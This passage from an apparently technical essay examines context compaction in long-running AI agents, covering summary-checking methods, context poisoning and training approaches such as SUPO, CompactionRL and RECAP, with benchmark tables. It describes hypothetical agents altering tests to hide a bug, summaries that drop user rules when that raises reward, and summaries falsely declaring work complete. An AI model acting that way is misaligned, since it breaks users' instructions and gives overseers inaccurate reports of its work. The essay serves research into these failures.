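Source-Judged Compaction can't detect an omission, because it examines only the entries that are there. If omissions cause about 90% of compaction failures, this is a serious limitation. But most of the failures that Min and Chen traced on AppWorld involved an altered request or an invented task. The difference may come from the type of task, since AppWorld requests often depend on exact wording, whereas a web search depends on keeping track of many candidates. OpenClaw's harness also checks that its summaries preserve identifiers, which may prevent some omissions.

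Slipstream might have prevented the mistake with the movie list even if its judge had missed the altered request. The agent would have kept working from its full history for a few more steps, perhaps long enough to send the right titles before the summary took effect.

That advantage disappears when a problem takes longer to show. Slipstream reports that 97% of the errors it traced in web research first became visible one step after compaction, compared with only 60% in coding, where 12% took more than three steps. The loss of a safety rule can take far longer to show, because the rule may not matter until a request conflicts with it. In the date bug example, the agent's next three steps might involve only the parser. Those steps would not show the judge that the summary had dropped the instruction about the tests folder.

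Slipstream is also a poor defense against context poisoning. If the Pokémon agent's context already contains the false claim that it needs tea, the agent will spend its next steps looking for tea, and a summary that lists this as open work will score well. Source-Judged Compaction has a better chance of removing the claim, although the model could then generate it again from its training.

A harness could run both checks, since the source check mainly removes additions and the other mainly restores omissions. The source check would have to run first, because it might otherwise delete a correct repair. Rules that matter only much later would still need to be pinned.

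## Does training on compacted histories solve the problem?

Developers can also train a model to write summaries and continue from them, so that compacted contexts are already familiar when the model is deployed. *ReSum* gives this as its reason for training, since agents may at first reason poorly from a question and a summary, a pattern "not encountered during training". Training could reduce the effect of the differences between summaries and ordinary text, though it doesn't remove those differences.

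### What developers report

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In OpenAI's internal tests, it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the training worked or how much it helped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, but the new model ran at a higher reasoning setting and differed in other ways.

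*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, trained its own model, Composer. Composer summarizes its own context during training, and the final reward covers the summaries as well as the actions. After this training, the summarizing prompt needs little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and the summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cursor's best hand-written prompt was thousands of tokens long and produced summaries of more than 5,000. Cassano and Rush report that the trained summaries halved the error from compaction, but they don't define that error, and they measured it on an internal benchmark.

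GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was also trained this way, using the method from *CompactionRL*. That paper reports detailed results for two smaller models but not for GLM-5.2.

### How the reward reaches a summary

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. An attempt with K compactions splits into K + 1 segments. Each compaction ends one segment with a summary, and the next segment starts with the instructions and that summary. Training scores the attempt only at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and applies that score to every segment.

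Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, showed that a developer can simply add up what each segment contributes. Leaving out some refinements, training changes the model's weights in the direction

E[R × Σ ∇ log π(output | context at that point)].

R is the final score, and the sum runs over all the actions and summaries in the attempt. Each ∇ log π is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make one of these outputs more likely.

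The SUPO method replaces R with (R − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over eight attempts at the same task. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every output in a successful attempt gets a weight of about 1.7, and every output in a failed one gets −0.6. A summary that left out an important file path still gets 1.7 if the agent happened to find the file again. Good summaries should get a higher average weight over many attempts, but the signal is noisy.

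Lu and colleagues tested SUPO on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy reached 53% with SUPO and 39% with ordinary training. Both agents had a window of 64,000 tokens, but the SUPO agent could use up to three windows per question, so part of the gain probably came from having more room to search. On function-calling puzzles, where both agents could use the same total number of tokens, the gain was 3.2 points.

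ReSum, another earlier method from 2025, also applies the final score to every segment, but it trains only the agent and has a separate model write the summaries. Adding summaries without training the agent raised scores by 4.5% on average, and training added another 8.2%. In the same study, ordinary training without summaries carried over poorly to working with them, so much of the 8.2% gain probably came from practice in reading summaries.

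### CompactionRL

CompactionRL (July 2026) tries to make the training signal less noisy. A second model, called a critic, estimates from the current context how well the attempt is likely to go, and training compares the result with that estimate. The method also multiplies each segment's credit by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is slightly below 1, so earlier segments get less credit. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary with 10,000 tokens after it would get about 37% of the credit.

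The researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters and a window of 64,000 tokens, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters and a window of 80,000. They allowed at most three compactions per attempt and kept the last two steps word for word. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB), averaged over three test runs:

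| Reinforcement learning | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE | Flash, TB | Air, SWE | Air, TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

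The paper's headline gains of 4.9 to 6.7 points are the differences between the second row and the last. Some of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general. The last row beats the better of the two rows for ordinary training by 2.6 to 3.9 points. A version of SUPO that the researchers built for comparison scored 61.8% and 21.3% with GLM-4.5-Air, so the changes to the training signal seem to matter.

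The agent in the fifth row practiced on compacted histories but was not trained on the summaries it wrote. On SWE-bench, this beat ordinary training tested with compaction by 6.3 points for Flash and 2.0 for Air. On Terminal-Bench, there was a gain only when the researchers also trained the agent on its summaries. Getting used to compacted contexts is therefore only part of what the models learned.

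Another way to get better summaries is to have a different model write them. Without any reinforcement learning, Flash solved 55.5% of the SWE-bench problems when Qwen3.5-27B wrote its summaries, almost as many as after CompactionRL.

The best evidence about familiarity comes from a test that gave GLM-4.5-Air either compaction or a single window of 160,000 tokens. These are its SWE-bench scores:

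| Reinforcement learning | With compaction | One long window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary, in the long window | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 61.8 |

Each trained version did better in the kind of context it was trained on, as we would expect if familiarity matters. But the evidence is not strong, because the gap in the second row is small and all three versions did slightly better with compaction on Terminal-Bench.

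### RECAP

A final score is a poor measure of any one summary, because so much happens between the summary and the end of the task. In RECAP, Jiang and colleagues add an earlier signal. They let the model continue from the compacted history h̃, then compare the probability it gave each token with the probability the same model would have given that token after the full history h. If the summary preserved what the agent needed, the two sets of probabilities should be close.

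The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence mentioned earlier,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q),

where p stands for the probabilities given h̃ and q for those given h. RECAP adds up the divergence over all the tokens in the agent's later actions, until the next compaction or the end of the task.

To see how it works, suppose the agent with the date bug has only two possible actions: fix February 29 or try the other library again. With its full history, which records the time zone problem, it chooses the fix 90% of the time. After a summary that omits the time zone problem, it chooses the fix only 60% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

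0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

With a better summary, the agent chooses the fix 85% of the time, and the divergence is only about 0.01.

RECAP uses this comparison in two ways:

- **To train the summary.** The summary's reward is the divergence with a minus sign, so the better summary gets −0.01 and the worse one −0.31.
- **To train the actions.** Each action gets log(q / p). After the worse summary, trying the library gets log(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ −1.39, and choosing the fix gets log(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41. The agent learns to act as it would have with the full history, even when the summary is poor.

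Both signals come from attempts the model makes anyway, so RECAP needs no extra runs. It multiplies them by a weight, λ, and adds them to the usual signal from task success.

Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and at most three compactions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four test runs:

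| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task success only | 32K, compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Task success and summary signal | 32K, compaction | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Task success and action signal | 32K, compaction | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| RECAP (both signals) | 32K, compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task success only | 128K, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

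RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training on task success alone. It nearly matched the long-window model on search but scored 4.4 points lower on coding. Neither signal helped much by itself, perhaps because better summaries help little if the agent hasn't learned to act on them.

The coding result depends heavily on λ. Of the four values Jiang and colleagues tried, two scored 46.3% and 46.5%, no better than task success alone. They properly used 100 separate problems to choose the best value, but it beat the runner-up by only one problem. The search result depends less on λ, since all four values scored at least 60%.

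### Learning to preserve drift

RECAP treats the model with the full history as the teacher, so it has the conflict between fidelity and correction built in. Suppose the date agent has already changed four tests and, with its full history, would change another one 70% of the time. A summary that leaves this probability at 70% has a divergence of 0, the best possible result. A summary that points out the programmer's rule and lowers the probability to 5% has a divergence of

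0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.7) + 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.3) ≈ 0.96.

That is about three times the penalty for omitting the time zone problem. The action signal has the same fault. After the corrective summary, leaving the tests alone gets log(0.3 / 0.95) ≈ −1.15, which makes the agent less likely to leave them alone in future.

The reward for task success can counteract this. If the final check uses the programmer's original tests, an agent that changed the tests to hide a bug will fail, and training will make its actions and summaries less likely. Jiang and colleagues also chose small values of λ, 0.1 for search and 0.03 for coding. The danger is greatest when the drift doesn't affect the final score.

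### Rules that the reward doesn't test

Many of a user's rules have no effect on whether the finished work passes its tests. Losing a rule against using the internet might even raise an agent's score. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time when its summary keeps that rule and 60% when the summary drops it, training will favor summaries that drop the rule.

CompactionRL deliberately doesn't reward summary quality separately, on the grounds that hand-designed measures may miss what the agent will need. This seems to work for requirements that affect success. A judge model scored how well summaries preserved the task's requirements on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.00 after CompactionRL and 3.67 after ordinary training, the largest difference among the five criteria. But the weaker summaries repeatedly declared the work complete because it passed the tests, even though it still violated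 an explicit requirement. Neither CompactionRL nor RECAP measures whether agents keep following rules that don't affect the score.

Cassano and Rush print one of Composer's summaries that shows how this could matter. The user had asked for a version of the video game Doom that would run in vm.js, a simulator the user supplied. Composer solved the task in 170 turns, and the summary, written partway through, lists extensive changes to vm.js among the finished work. The request didn't say whether the agent could edit that file, so the changes may have been acceptable. If the user had forbidden them, a summary like this would still have listed them as finished work, and a reward based only on whether the game ran might not have discouraged that.

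SUPO and RECAP may also give models little practice in preserving a user's rules, because both restore the original instructions word for word after every compaction. The agent isn't penalized in training for leaving one of those rules out of its summary. If it does the same in a harness that doesn't keep the user's request, such as Anthropic's compaction with its default settings, the rule could be lost.

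Developers could address this by adding incidental rules to the training tasks, introducing some partway through a task, and withholding the reward when the agent breaks one. OpenAI may have done something like this when it trained its long-running model to remember instructions better. Such training would help most with the kinds of rules developers thought to include.

### More compactions than in training

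The training runs contain few compactions. CompactionRL and RECAP allow three, and SUPO allows two in search and seven in the function-calling puzzles. *ECHO* (2026), a related method that restores selected earlier steps instead of writing a summary, allows five rebuilds of the context. The 1,000-step task described earlier would need about 15 compactions.

Many attempts don't reach these limits. Before training, GLM-4.7-Flash compacted its history about once per task in CompactionRL's SWE-bench tests. The trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of the problems with no compactions allowed, 65.3% with one and 66.4% with up to three, so most of the gain came from the first.

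The few results from tests with more compactions than in training are encouraging. Lu and colleagues report that allowing more summaries than in training improved SUPO's search results by up to 7.0%. Jiang and colleagues reduced the window to 16,000 tokens and allowed eight windows per task, or up to seven compactions. RECAP's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus stayed between 60% and 63% for windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, whereas a model trained in a long window without compaction did much worse in short ones. *Reasoning Cache* makes the larger claim that a method that alternates between reasoning and summarizing can extend to lengths ten times those seen in training.

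But the RECAP test kept the total at 128,000 tokens, about a twentieth of what the 1,000-step task would produce. Compacting a short task more often is different from running a longer one, in which the agent may have to retain a detail for hours before needing it.

RECAP's objective also does little to protect such details. It scores each compaction only on the actions before the next one, so omitting a fact that matters only after that is not penalized. At the second compaction, the "full history" that serves as the teacher already contains the first summary in place of the early steps. If the first summary dropped a rule that the user gave partway through the task, the teacher lacks the rule too, and the second summary can score perfectly without it.

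Small changes can therefore add up. If each of 15 compactions changes the probability of a given action by at most 2 percentage points, the total change could reach 30 points, although some changes may cancel out. A possible remedy is to compare the agent's later actions with what the model would do given the original, unsummarized history. This would be practical in RECAP's experiments, where the whole history fits into 128,000 tokens, but not for tasks that outgrow the largest available context window.
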